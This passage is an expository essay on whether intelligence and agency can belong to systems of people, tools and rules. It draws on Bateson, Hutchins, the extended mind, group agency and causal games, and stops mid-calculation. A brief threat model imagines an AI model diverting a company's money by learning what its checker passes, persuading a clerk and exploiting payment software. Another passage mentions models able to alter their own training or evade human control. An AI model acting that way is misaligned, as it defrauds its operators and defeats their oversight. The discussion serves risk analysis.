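# Whether intelligence can belong to a socio-technical system rather than a single machine, and what follows for AI risk analysis

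## What does it mean to say that a system, and not a machine, is intelligent?

Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly treated intelligence as something an individual person, animal or machine has. Another line of thought credits intelligence to whole arrangements of people, tools and rules, because a laboratory or a tax office can do things that nobody inside it could do alone. AI has made this old disagreement matter in practice, because anyone who assesses its dangers has to choose a unit of analysis, which is the thing whose capability, goals or risk is under assessment. That could be the trained program at the centre of a product, the whole product, the company that runs it or the economy in which it operates.

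Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that human intelligence is already collective, and that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems rather than one colossal machine. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy: "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". The quoted sentence could mean that the accounting system got more done than the scribe could, that it had purposes of its own, or merely that a historian of Sumer should study the system before the scribe. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

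### Intelligence as success at varied tasks

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, compared dozens of definitions and found that they commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent, tie it to success at some goal, and stress adaptation to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features into a single definition, in which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among those closest to a consensus. It requires neither consciousness nor a brain.

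Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action a, so that a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… builds up. The agent is a function π that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will learn to guess differently. The overall measure adds up such results across every environment that a computer could simulate:

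Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments carry more weight.

The formula doesn't restrict what π can be, although most of the definitions in the survey presuppose an individual. Legg and Hutter allow it to be an algorithm, or even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. It could also be a committee in which one member counts the heads, another estimates the bias and a third calls out the guess. The score would belong to the committee, because only the committee's guess enters the calculation.

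Whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward. A high score therefore establishes capability, which is what a model or system can reliably accomplish, whatever it aims at, but not agency in the fuller sense, which means having goals and representations of the world and acting on those representations to pursue the goals. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) draws a similar distinction and suggests that intelligence may not belong exclusively to discrete, centrally controlled agents.

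Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, looks beyond the individual for a different reason, arguing that even an intelligence we describe in the singular depends on cultural transmission, institutions and incentives. That seems right about people, but intelligence can depend on these things without belonging to the system that includes them. A pianist needs teachers and piano makers, but the pianist does the playing. To credit a system with intelligence, one has to show that its current operation produces the result, which requires examining what passes between its parts.

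### From a language model to a socio-technical system

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what text should come next by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes such a model from an AI system, which adds other components to make a usable product. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

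The prompts, tools, memory and control program around a model make up its scaffold. The control program typically gives the model a task, looks in the reply for an instruction such as a web search or a piece of code to run, carries it out, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats the cycle. A model set up to take actions over many steps with tools is an AI agent, and several agents that exchange messages or share an environment form a multi-agent system. The same model can be used in all these settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that autonomy is a property of the whole deployment rather than a fixed attribute of the model. It also points out that a system of limited ability can still matter a great deal if it is widely used or holds a critical position.

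A socio-technical system consists of people, machines, rules and records that depend on one another to get something done. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) analyses one that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI program forecasts, 200 seconds ahead, whether leaking gas will exceed the concentration at which it can burn, and control-room operators can act on its warning before an automatic emergency shutdown begins. The paper lists five attributes of such systems: interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. Its example of emergence is a complacent culture that grows out of a very reliable program and poorly trained, inattentive staff. To illustrate non-linearity, it describes a minor sensor glitch that coincides with an operator's slight doubt, so that no one acts on a critical warning.

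The hydrogen case also shows what writers on this subject mean by the circulation of information. A leak changes a sensor reading, the program turns the reading into a warning, an operator responds to the warning by closing a valve, and the closed valve changes the concentration of gas that the sensor reads next. Each part changes the signal and passes it on, and no single part performs the whole computation. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins built accounts of thinking on loops of this kind. Even a thermostat has such a loop, though. On Legg and Hutter's definition, success across many different tasks would make a loop intelligent.

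*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components, because it arises through their interaction. Such behaviour need not be mysterious, since someone who knows both the components and how they connect may well be able to predict it. Testing each component alone will probably miss it.

### A purchasing office

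A mid-sized company's purchasing office might use two language models. One reads the stock records and suppliers' messages and drafts orders. The other checks each draft and passes any price within 4 per cent of the last price paid. A clerk approves the drafts that pass, and a payment system pays for the approved orders. The goods arrive, the stock records change, and the second model checks the next order against the price just paid.

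Suppose one supplier raises its price by 4 per cent every month. Every order passes. After twelve increases the office is paying about 60 per cent more than at the start (1.04¹² ≈ 1.60), and every part has followed its instructions.

The payment ledger contains all the prices, but nothing in the office compares them. Legg and Hutter raise a similar puzzle about whether a library is intelligent, and suggest treating information as mere data unless someone or something can put it to effective use. By that standard, neither the office nor anyone in it knows about the increase. If the company added a monthly report comparing prices over the past year, and required the clerk to act on it, the office would know, with the same two models and the same clerk.

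It is harder to say who decides. The clerk has the formal power to approve orders, but sees only drafts that have already passed, with the supplier and quantity filled in. If three hundred arrive in a day, approval may mean little. Nobody decided to accept a 60 per cent increase. The clerk's signature determines who is accountable for an order within the company, which is a separate question from what produced the order.

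Who could cause harm depends on the threat model, which specifies a possible source of harm, the path it would take, and what would stop it. In one threat model, a greedy supplier exploits the checker's moving standard. A fixed reference price would stop that, but a better drafting model might not. In another, the drafting model is highly capable and its training has left it disposed to divert money. It could infer from rejected drafts what the checker lets through, write persuasive notes to the clerk, or find a flaw in the payment software. The office's layout would affect how far it got, but any other office that installed the model would face the same danger.

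### Three claims that often travel together

The capability claim is that systems can do what none of their parts can do. The agency claim is that systems can have goals that none of their parts has. The method claim is that analysts should assess risk at the level of systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) puts forward versions of all three. It describes a group of AI agents that divides up a financial report and so has a capability that no member has. It suggests that such groups may have motivational states distinct from their members', as firms may, and it proposes safeguards for the interactions between agents as well as for each agent. The three claims are consistent, but accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.

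The purchasing office supports the capability claim. It can turn a shortage of printer paper into an approved and paid order, although the drafting model has no access to money and the payment system cannot read a supplier's message. Some of these limits come from a lack of permission rather than skill, because a strong model with the password to the bank account might do the whole job alone. The claim is more interesting when no part could do the job alone even with every permission. In either case, the office need not have a goal of its own. The price drift looks like a policy of enriching the supplier, but nothing in the office represents that aim. If the drafting model is the dangerous one described above, it may well be the most useful thing to assess, whatever the office as a whole can do.

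A sports club can illustrate the agency claim on its own. Its three founders want a pool, a gym and a running track respectively, but their rules require a plan that all of them can accept. They settle on tennis courts, which none of them wanted, and the club's officers pursue that plan for ten years, recording it in the minutes and budget. If a club can have goals at all (philosophers attach conditions to that), this one has a goal that no founder has. It may also be slower and clumsier at building tennis courts than any founder would be alone, in which case the example doesn't support the capability claim. If the only serious danger is that the treasurer, who alone can draw on the account, will empty it, an assessor should focus on the treasurer.

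The method claim, that risk should be analysed at the level of the system, can hold even if the system is no more intelligent than its parts and has no group mind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue for it using the example of phishing, in which fraudulent emails lure people to harmful web pages or attachments. The email itself may be an ordinary request to click on a link before a deadline. The malicious content is behind the link, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it, so the only model that would never write phishing emails is one that refuses to write emails at all. They admit exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they say that the argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. The argument also depends on the model lacking context. An AI agent that builds the fraudulent page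 as well as writing the email has much more of that context, although an attacker can still split the work between separate sessions.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against misuse mainly outside models, so they disagree with O'Keefe about safeguards. But where to look for a danger and where to block it are separate choices. An analyst could trace a path to harm through the whole purchasing office and then find that the easiest place to block it is the drafting model.

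To accept the method claim is to take the system-level view, which centres risk analysis on the capabilities and tendencies of the whole arrangement of models, people, tools and rules, whereas the model-level view centres it on those of a single trained model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, find a similar split between two professions. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car in the road layout, speed limits and weather where it will be used. Researchers working on the most advanced AI typically ask about properties that hold across applications, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

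The choice between studying the system and studying the machine affects which risks an analyst finds. Engineers traditionally write risk as a set of triplets, R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, in which s is an accident scenario, f its likelihood and c its possible harms. A test of the checking model alone would list prices wrongly passed or rejected, but not the 60 per cent increase, because every pass was correct by the rule. Flehmig and colleagues would add a factor for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together, with values above 1 increasing the risk. This factor records something the triplets leave out, but somebody still has to think of the missing scenario.

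Analysts who take the system-level view must also decide where the system stops. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic company that develops advanced AI, and draws the boundary at the edge of the organisation. It looks inside the company because AI models there may have write access to its code, its infrastructure and possibly their own training and evaluation. The analysis does not depend on the company having a mind. A similar boundary around the purchasing office would include the clerk and the ledger but leave out the supplier whose monthly increases started the drift, so an analyst worried about overcharging would have to draw it wider.

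## Why do some cognitive scientists say that thinking happens outside a single head?

Researchers who study the mind were asking where a system ends long before anyone asked this about AI companies. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) held that a mind is a circuit, and that many of the circuits people think with run out through their hands and back in through their eyes. He therefore disagreed with most people, who would say that a mind ends at the skull or the skin. He came to see the mind as a circuit after attending the Macy conferences that followed the Second World War, where mathematicians, engineers and physiologists were developing cybernetics, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves.

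### Mind as a circuit

Bateson gives the example of a man felling a tree with an axe, who adjusts each stroke to the shape of the cut left by the last one. A difference in the tree produces a difference on the man's retina, then in his brain, his muscles, the swing of the axe, and the tree again. Bateson defines a unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". He credits the self-correction to the whole loop, including the tree, whereas the man will say that he cut down the tree, as if a self inside him had acted on an object outside.

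Bateson's example of a blind man finding his way with a stick raises the same problem. Bateson calls it nonsense to ask whether the man's self begins at the handle, at the tip or halfway along. The stick carries information, as the nerves in the man's arm do, and a boundary anywhere along that path would leave out part of what explains how he walks.

Bateson sets four conditions for a mental system. It responds to differences, and information about those differences travels around closed loops. Many of its parts respond with their own energy, as a kicked dog does but a kicked stone does not. It also corrects itself by trial and error, and may either settle into a steady state or run out of control. He thinks a redwood forest, a coral reef and a human society all have the necessary structure. He says the man, the computer and the environment think together as one system, and the computer alone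 does not think, except in the very simple sense that it may regulate its own temperature with a sensor and a fan.

Most of Bateson's argument rests on these conditions, since a reader who accepts them needs little more to conclude that there are minds in forests. Someone who believes that a mind needs beliefs or experiences has little reason to accept the conditions. The conditions also don't account for how much each part contributes. Felling the tree requires both the tree and the woodcutter's brain, but only the brain could go on to mend the axe or plan a house. Bateson's point about explanation is stronger, because understanding why the tenth stroke landed where it did requires looking at the cut left by the ninth.

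### How a navigation team fixes a ship's position

Edwin Hutchins made a far more detailed case from fieldwork on US Navy ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the team on a ship's navigation bridge as a single cognitive and computational system.

Near land, the team had to mark the ship's position on a paper chart every few minutes. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, looked at landmarks through telescopic sights and read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees. They reported the numbers by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. The plotter, standing beside the recorder, set each bearing on a protractor with a long arm, laid the arm across the landmark's symbol on the chart, and drew a pencil line. The ship had to be somewhere on that line. For example, if a lighthouse lies due north and a water tower due east, the ship must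 be at the one point on the chart that is due south of the lighthouse and due west of the tower.

Two bearing lines are enough to fix a position, but navigators try to plot a third because it exposes mistakes. Three perfect bearings would meet at a point, but real ones form a small triangle. A large triangle means there was an error somewhere between sighting the landmarks and plotting the lines on the chart. Hutchins writes in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that navigators grow more anxious as the triangle grows.

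They must then estimate where the ship will be at the next fix and choose landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles. If a bearing to a landmark two nautical miles away is wrong by one degree, the pencil line will be about 65 metres off at the ship's position. This error moves the fix by about 65 metres if the other line crosses at a right angle, but by about 370 metres if it crosses at only 10 degrees. The choice of landmarks goes back to the bearing takers, and the cycle starts again.

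Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes an early account by Hutchins of how a crew works out its ship's position, in which every step "is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, the steps compute the position. Hutchins means "compute" literally. People and instruments create representations, change their form and pass them on, just as cognitive scientists had supposed the mind does with symbols inside the head.

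No member of the team performs this whole computation. Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, point out that a bearing taker may treat a bearing as just three digits on a scale. The plotter has to recover the direction the digits stand for, and depends on others to sight the landmarks. But for most of a voyage one person does all the navigation alone. Sailors also start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so the plotter has usually done everyone else's job. Near land the work can exceed any individual's capabilities, probably because there is too much to do in a few minutes and in several places at once. The team can then do what no member could do alone, though this does not seem to involve a kind of thought that no member could follow.

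The team's mistakes are better evidence that a group can have properties of its own. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly many errors, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them, so the finished fixes did not reveal how many had occurred. The triangle exposed some errors. Sailors overheard other errors and often understood the cause because they had once held the job where the error arose. Some ships also had an evaluator, who watched the calculation without taking part in it. If the evaluator joined in, the team might make fewer errors but miss more of those it made. Testing each sailor alone would therefore give a poor estimate of how often the team plotted the ship in the wrong place.

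Every team in the study worked satisfactorily, so the study is a poor guide to how often such arrangements fail. Hutchins warns that groups do not always do better than individuals. He also simulated communities of simple neural networks and found, to his surprise, that more communication did not always improve their results.

He argues more broadly that cognitive science made "a fundamental category error" when it treated what a person can do with colleagues and tools as a property of what is inside the person. He sees human cognition as a social and cultural process at bottom, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas extend this view to AI. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. A psychologist who attributes the protractor's accuracy to the plotter's brain is mistaken, but that mistake does not show that the protractor thinks.

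### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued from a smaller system, one person with one tool. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while making it with a button takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these figures, also found that players often press the button to see whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to put it.

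Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since the computation is the same and whether thinking stops at the skull is the question in dispute. They generalise this into what philosophers call the parity principle, which says that a process in the outside world is cognitive if it would count as cognitive in the head.

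That argument is about processing. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates it from a more contentious argument about beliefs, which Clark and Chalmers make with two imaginary New Yorkers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

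A sceptic could say that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this makes every explanation of his behaviour needlessly long, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men's beliefs must differ because of something outside their bodies. This second argument is weaker, because the sceptic can say that both men began with the same belief about their notebooks and formed different beliefs about the museum on reading them.

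The argument does not require the notebook to be conscious. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone, and they point out that much of what psychologists call cognition, such as retrieving memories, is unconscious.

Otto's notebook extends Otto's mind, but Blomberg observes that there may be no one person whose mind the navigation team extends. He considers whether a test from the philosopher John Haugeland could help with such cases. Under this test, something is a separate component if far more information flows within it than between it and everything else. The test would split the navigation team into separate components, since the telephone line between a bearing taker and the recorder carries only a few numbers at a time. It would probably split the purchasing office too, where the two models and the clerk exchange short written drafts. Someone can therefore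 accept the argument about Otto and still deny that either group has a mind.

### Does a pencil think?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument at an earlier stage. They say its proponents conclude that a tool is part of the thinking merely because it interacts with a thinker. Their chapter "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

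Clark and Chalmers write that when a person and an external thing interact in both directions, they form a coupled system that can be seen as cognitive in its own right. They compare this to a fish that swims efficiently by exploiting eddies in the water, some of which its own tail has made, and they call the fish and the eddies together a swimming machine. This leaves them open to the objection that the eddies help the fish swim but don't do any of the swimming themselves.

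The joke is less effective against the parity principle, which relies on what the tool does rather than on mere contact with a thinker. Clark also replies in *Supersizing the Mind* that a pencil can be part of a system that thinks without thinking itself, just as a single neuron does not think but belongs to a brain that does.

Adams and Aizawa therefore need an independent account of what makes a process cognitive. Part of their answer is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed to read it that way. They also make the empirical claim, which could turn out to be false, that all the processes found so far with the mark of cognition happen in brains. They accept calling what Hutchins studied "naturally occurring computation". The dispute is then about whether meaning that depends on convention can ever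 be part of a thought, and someone who does long multiplication on paper might well say that it can.

### If a notebook, why not a library?

Another worry is that if the mind can extend beyond the head, there is no limit to what it can include. Otto's notebook might be acceptable as part of his mind, but a telephone directory or the whole internet would be absurd. Clark and Chalmers answer with conditions that the notebook meets. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he reads there without checking, and consciously accepted each entry in the past. An unread library book fails most of these conditions, and so does a web page found in a search. The last condition is the least secure, since people hold many beliefs they picked up without noticing.

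These conditions can limit what counts as part of Otto's mind, but they help little with a group, because no single person in it does the trusting. Bateson accepts that mind spreads widely, even into forests. Hutchins lets the boundary move with the task, so a bearing taker's system includes the scale in the sight while the bearing taker is reading it, and something else a moment later. That works for describing a job, but it would be awkward for anyone who wanted to say that a mind persists through the day.

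The parity principle could also make the mind smaller. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon suggested treating memory in the brain as an outside resource that the real thinking consults. Clark and Chalmers admit that this treats inner and outer memory alike, as parity demands, but suspect that it would shrink the mind too far for most people's tastes. Parity alone doesn't settle whether both kinds of memory belong to the mind or neither does.

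Robert Rupert takes a more moderate view. He says that cognitive processes "depend very heavily, in hitherto unexpected ways" on tools and surroundings but take place inside the organism. On this view, the blind man's stick supports his thinking but is not part of it. Rupert argues that this explains the evidence at least as well as the extended mind does. The Tetris timings partly support his argument, because both views predict that players will press a button that saves them 700 milliseconds.

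Clark replies that as people learn through practice, their brains come to rely on certain outside information being available, and that the inner and outer processes become so closely interwoven that it is artificial to treat one as the thinker and the other as an aid. This is persuasive in the case of an expert using a familiar instrument, but less so for someone who has just borrowed one.

Rupert is stricter about groups. He argues that the marks and messages members exchange are public signs, which are not mental representations according to several leading theories. The members' own thoughts, and what they tell each other, may then explain everything the group does. Blomberg suggests a possible exception. If a system computed with representations that were not any member's thoughts, an explanation in terms of the members would probably be inadequate, and it might be worth treating the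 whole system as a kind of agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out fuller conditions for doing so.

### The man in the Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man uses the rules to look up the shapes and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program, since the computer also only follows rules about shapes.

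According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and works outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system, Searle argued, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply answered that one body might then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one need not know what the Chinese-speaking one understands.

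Both sides already agree about what answers would come out, so asking more questions in Chinese will not settle this dispute. The ship example does not help much either, because the plotter understands the finished fix, even if a bearing taker can pass on three digits without thinking about direction, much like the man with his symbols. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore places knowledge of the ship's position in the plotter's head, and perhaps in one or two others, and denies that it is on the chart or spread through the team.

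### What a claim about capability needs

We can find out what the room can do without settling what it understands. The room answers questions in Chinese, which the man could not do without his rule book. Likewise, Adams, Aizawa and Rupert can all accept that a ship's navigation team computes a position while denying that the team thinks. Giere would even call the team a cognitive system, but only because it produces knowledge. He does not want to say that it believes or remembers anything. His usage is easy to misread because, as Michael Wheeler notes, cognitive scientists commonly treat "mind" and "cognition" as interchangeable.

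Showing that a system is more capable than its separate parts requires comparing them under the same conditions, since a navigator who copes alone in open water may be overwhelmed near a harbour. If one member of a five-person team did all the work of fixing the ship's position while the other four watched, the team would complete the task but would be no more capable than that member alone.

Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. That drop matters to a claim about capability whether or not the missing part belonged to a mind. But it is weak evidence of which part supplies the skill, because losing the plotter's only pencil would stop the fix as surely as losing the plotter. Replacing parts is more informative, because any other pencil would do, whereas a novice plotter would probably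 make the triangles larger. An assessor of the purchasing office could likewise put in a weaker drafting model, then restore the original and change the checker's rule, and compare how much each change affected what the office could buy. The capability might belong to the whole office and still depend mostly on one model.

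## When is a group an agent with goals of its own?

The purchasing office can do things that none of its parts can do, but that does not show that it has goals. The philosophers List and Pettit give the best-known account of what would show that a group has goals in *Group agency* (2011). They argue that some companies, churches and states really are agents, over and above their members.

### What a firm has and a crowd lacks

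In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for any agent, human or not. It must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to interact with its surroundings on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Consciousness is not among the conditions. List requires "at least" these three, but according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the 2011 book also treats them as sufficient.

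A crowd walking through a station is not an agent with goals of its own. Its members may form lanes without anyone planning it, and an engineer who knows about the lanes can predict how fast people will get through. But the crowd keeps no record of where it is and has no destination. If a gate closes, each pedestrian looks for another way to their own train.

A firm can meet all three conditions. Its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its board approves a plan and a budget, and its staff are authorized to sign contracts to carry out the plan. If the landlord of a planned shop pulls out, the staff look for another site. The sports club with the tennis courts also qualifies, since its officers recorded a plan and acted on it.

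A group can cooperate without being an agent. Workers on strike coordinate, may share an intention and bring about a result together, but List still locates the agency in the individual workers. A firm, by contrast, can remain an agent even while its directors fight about strategy for years, as long as we can't explain what the firm does without treating it as one.

### Three judges

List and Pettit argue that a group cannot form its beliefs simply by voting on each question, mainly because of a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for damages. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

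| | p: valid contract | q: defendant broke it | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, yet most accept p, most accept q, and most reject "p and q". A court that adopted all three majority findings could not give a coherent reason for its verdict.

The court could vote only on p and q and derive the verdict from the results. The defendant would then be liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it could vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable. To explain that verdict consistently, it would have to deny p or q, each of which a majority accepts. Either way, the court ends up with at least one view that most of its members reject.

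Changing the number of votes required won't prevent contradictions if the court's position on any proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, with the same threshold for every proposition. Suppose two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three propositions, which contradict each other. If two votes are not enough, the court rejects all three. Because it has to take a position on every question, it must then accept not-p, not-q and "both p and q", which also contradict each other.

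List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. No voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must handle every combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition alike. A group that wants to stay consistent has to give up one of these requirements. The most obvious option is to treat some propositions as premises and others as conclusions. The problem also arises over time. A board that votes for p in January and for q in June may find in September that most directors reject a conclusion that follows from those votes. It must then overrule the majority or revise an earlier judgment.

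A group can even make a decision that every one of its members would reject. In an example of Pettit's, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and they could bear the loss of pay. If there are three employees and each doubts a different point, separate votes on the points will all pass by two to one. The company then buys the device, although each employee would have voted against buying it.

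This shows that a group can hold a view that no member holds, but not that the group is an agent, because a spreadsheet could derive the same conclusion from the same votes. To be an agent, the company must also keep the judgment on record and act on it, for example by ordering the device and finding another supplier if the first fails to deliver.

Members can also manipulate the procedure by misrepresenting their views. If the court votes on the premises, Judge B can get the verdict she favours by pretending to doubt the contract as well. The court then rejects p by two votes to one, and the defendant pays nothing. An observer might predict this from knowing what each judge wanted, but not from treating the court as a single careful reasoner.

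### Are group goals only shorthand?

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University, thinks that when a group acts, only its individual members are agents. On his analysis, when two people paint a house together, there is one event, the painting of the house, and it has two agents. Each intends that they paint it according to a plan they share, and this doesn't require the pair to be a third agent. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, Ludwig considers an argument that the discursive dilemma refutes this analysis, and replies that the argument works only against a simplified version of it.

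He extends the approach to companies in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, where he identifies a corporation with its shareholders. If the shareholders do not run the business themselves, managers and employees act as their proxies, much as a lawyer can sign for a client. A company could have had entirely different members, but he does not consider this an objection because the group can consist of whoever holds the relevant position at each time.

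A reductionist can explain the purchase of the safety device in the same way. None of the owners wanted to buy it, but all of them intended to follow the procedure, and the procedure led to the purchase. "The company decided to buy it" would then be shorthand for three people, their votes and the rules they had accepted.

List replies that we cannot do without the shorthand of treating groups as agents. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as rational agents, and international relations scholars did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He argues that if the best explanation of an entity's behaviour has to attribute goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they cannot explain falling objects without it. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's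 picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

How much this proves depends on what "indispensable" means. An outsider who cannot interview ten thousand employees may have to think in terms of what the company wants, but that could reflect the outsider's ignorance more than anything about the company. List has a better case when the company keeps pursuing the same plan as its staff come and go, because an explanation that names particular people would miss what stays the same. In the case of Judge B, however, the explanation in terms of individuals is more accurate, and the court's apparent reasoning is partly a product of her tactics.

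Both sides expect a well-run company to buy the device, so which side is right may not matter much for predicting what the company will do next. It matters more for deciding who is to blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that the responsibility of some organisations does not reduce to that of their members.

### Treating a group as one agent

List compares his approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as having beliefs and goals. People and dogs pass this test, but a volcano fails because we can predict it better using geology. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize a similar idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent whose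 goals differ from those of every member.

A group can be modelled as a causal game, a diagram of who decides what, what depends on what, and what each decision-maker cares about. Every variable in the diagram has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. The mechanism behind a decision is a policy, which determines what the decision-maker does given what it observes. Policies can depend on one another. Suppose two people would rather spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Each person's best policy depends on the other's. A game's solutions are its Nash equilibria, the combinations in which every policy is a best response to the rest. This game has three: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each chooses at random with particular odds.

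A decision-maker S counts as an agent with utility function U if, in every context c, its policy is one that maximises expected utility:

policy of S in c ∈ argmax over s of E[U | s, c]

The context consists of all the other mechanisms, including other agents' policies and the way actions affect the world. Other standards of rationality can replace this one. By this definition alone, however, everything is an agent, because even a stone maximises a utility function that gives all outcomes the same score. Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are two contexts, c and c′, in which it behaves differently when its immediate inputs are the same:

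P(S | inputs, in context c) ≠ P(S | inputs, in context c′)

A thermostat closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 20 degrees. If an electrician connects the switch to a cooler instead of a heater, the thermostat still closes it below 20 degrees, and the room gets colder. A resident operating the switch by hand would stop once she learned that it now cooled the room. Her policy depends on what the switch does, so she can be a non-trivial agent, while the thermostat cannot. This standard is stricter than Bateson's requirement of a closed loop, which a working thermostat meets at least in part.

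The remaining step is to say when a simple model with one agent is faithful to a detailed model with many. This takes two translations. The first, τ, summarises detailed outcomes, for instance by adding up what every employee produces to get the firm's output. The second, ω, converts changes in the detailed mechanisms into changes in the simple ones, as when a tax on each worker's wages becomes a higher cost for the firm. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers, the following holds:

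P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the simple model after ω(y)

Here V and V* are the variables of the two models. An analyst must get the same answer whether they change something in the detailed model, let everyone in it respond and then summarise the result, or summarise the change first and see how the single agent responds. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

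### An actor and a critic

The smallest example in the paper is a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the actor, chooses actions, relying on the other part, the critic, to predict how much reward each action will bring.

In the one-step version, the actor chooses action 0 or action 1. The action affects whether the world ends up in state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Neither the actor nor the critic has getting the reward as its goal. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction y for the chosen action, so a high prediction gives it the same utility whether the prediction is true or false. The critic's utility is −(r − y)², where r is the actual reward, so correctly predicting no reward gives it the same utility as correctly predicting one.

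Suppose the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic's best predictions are:

- action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
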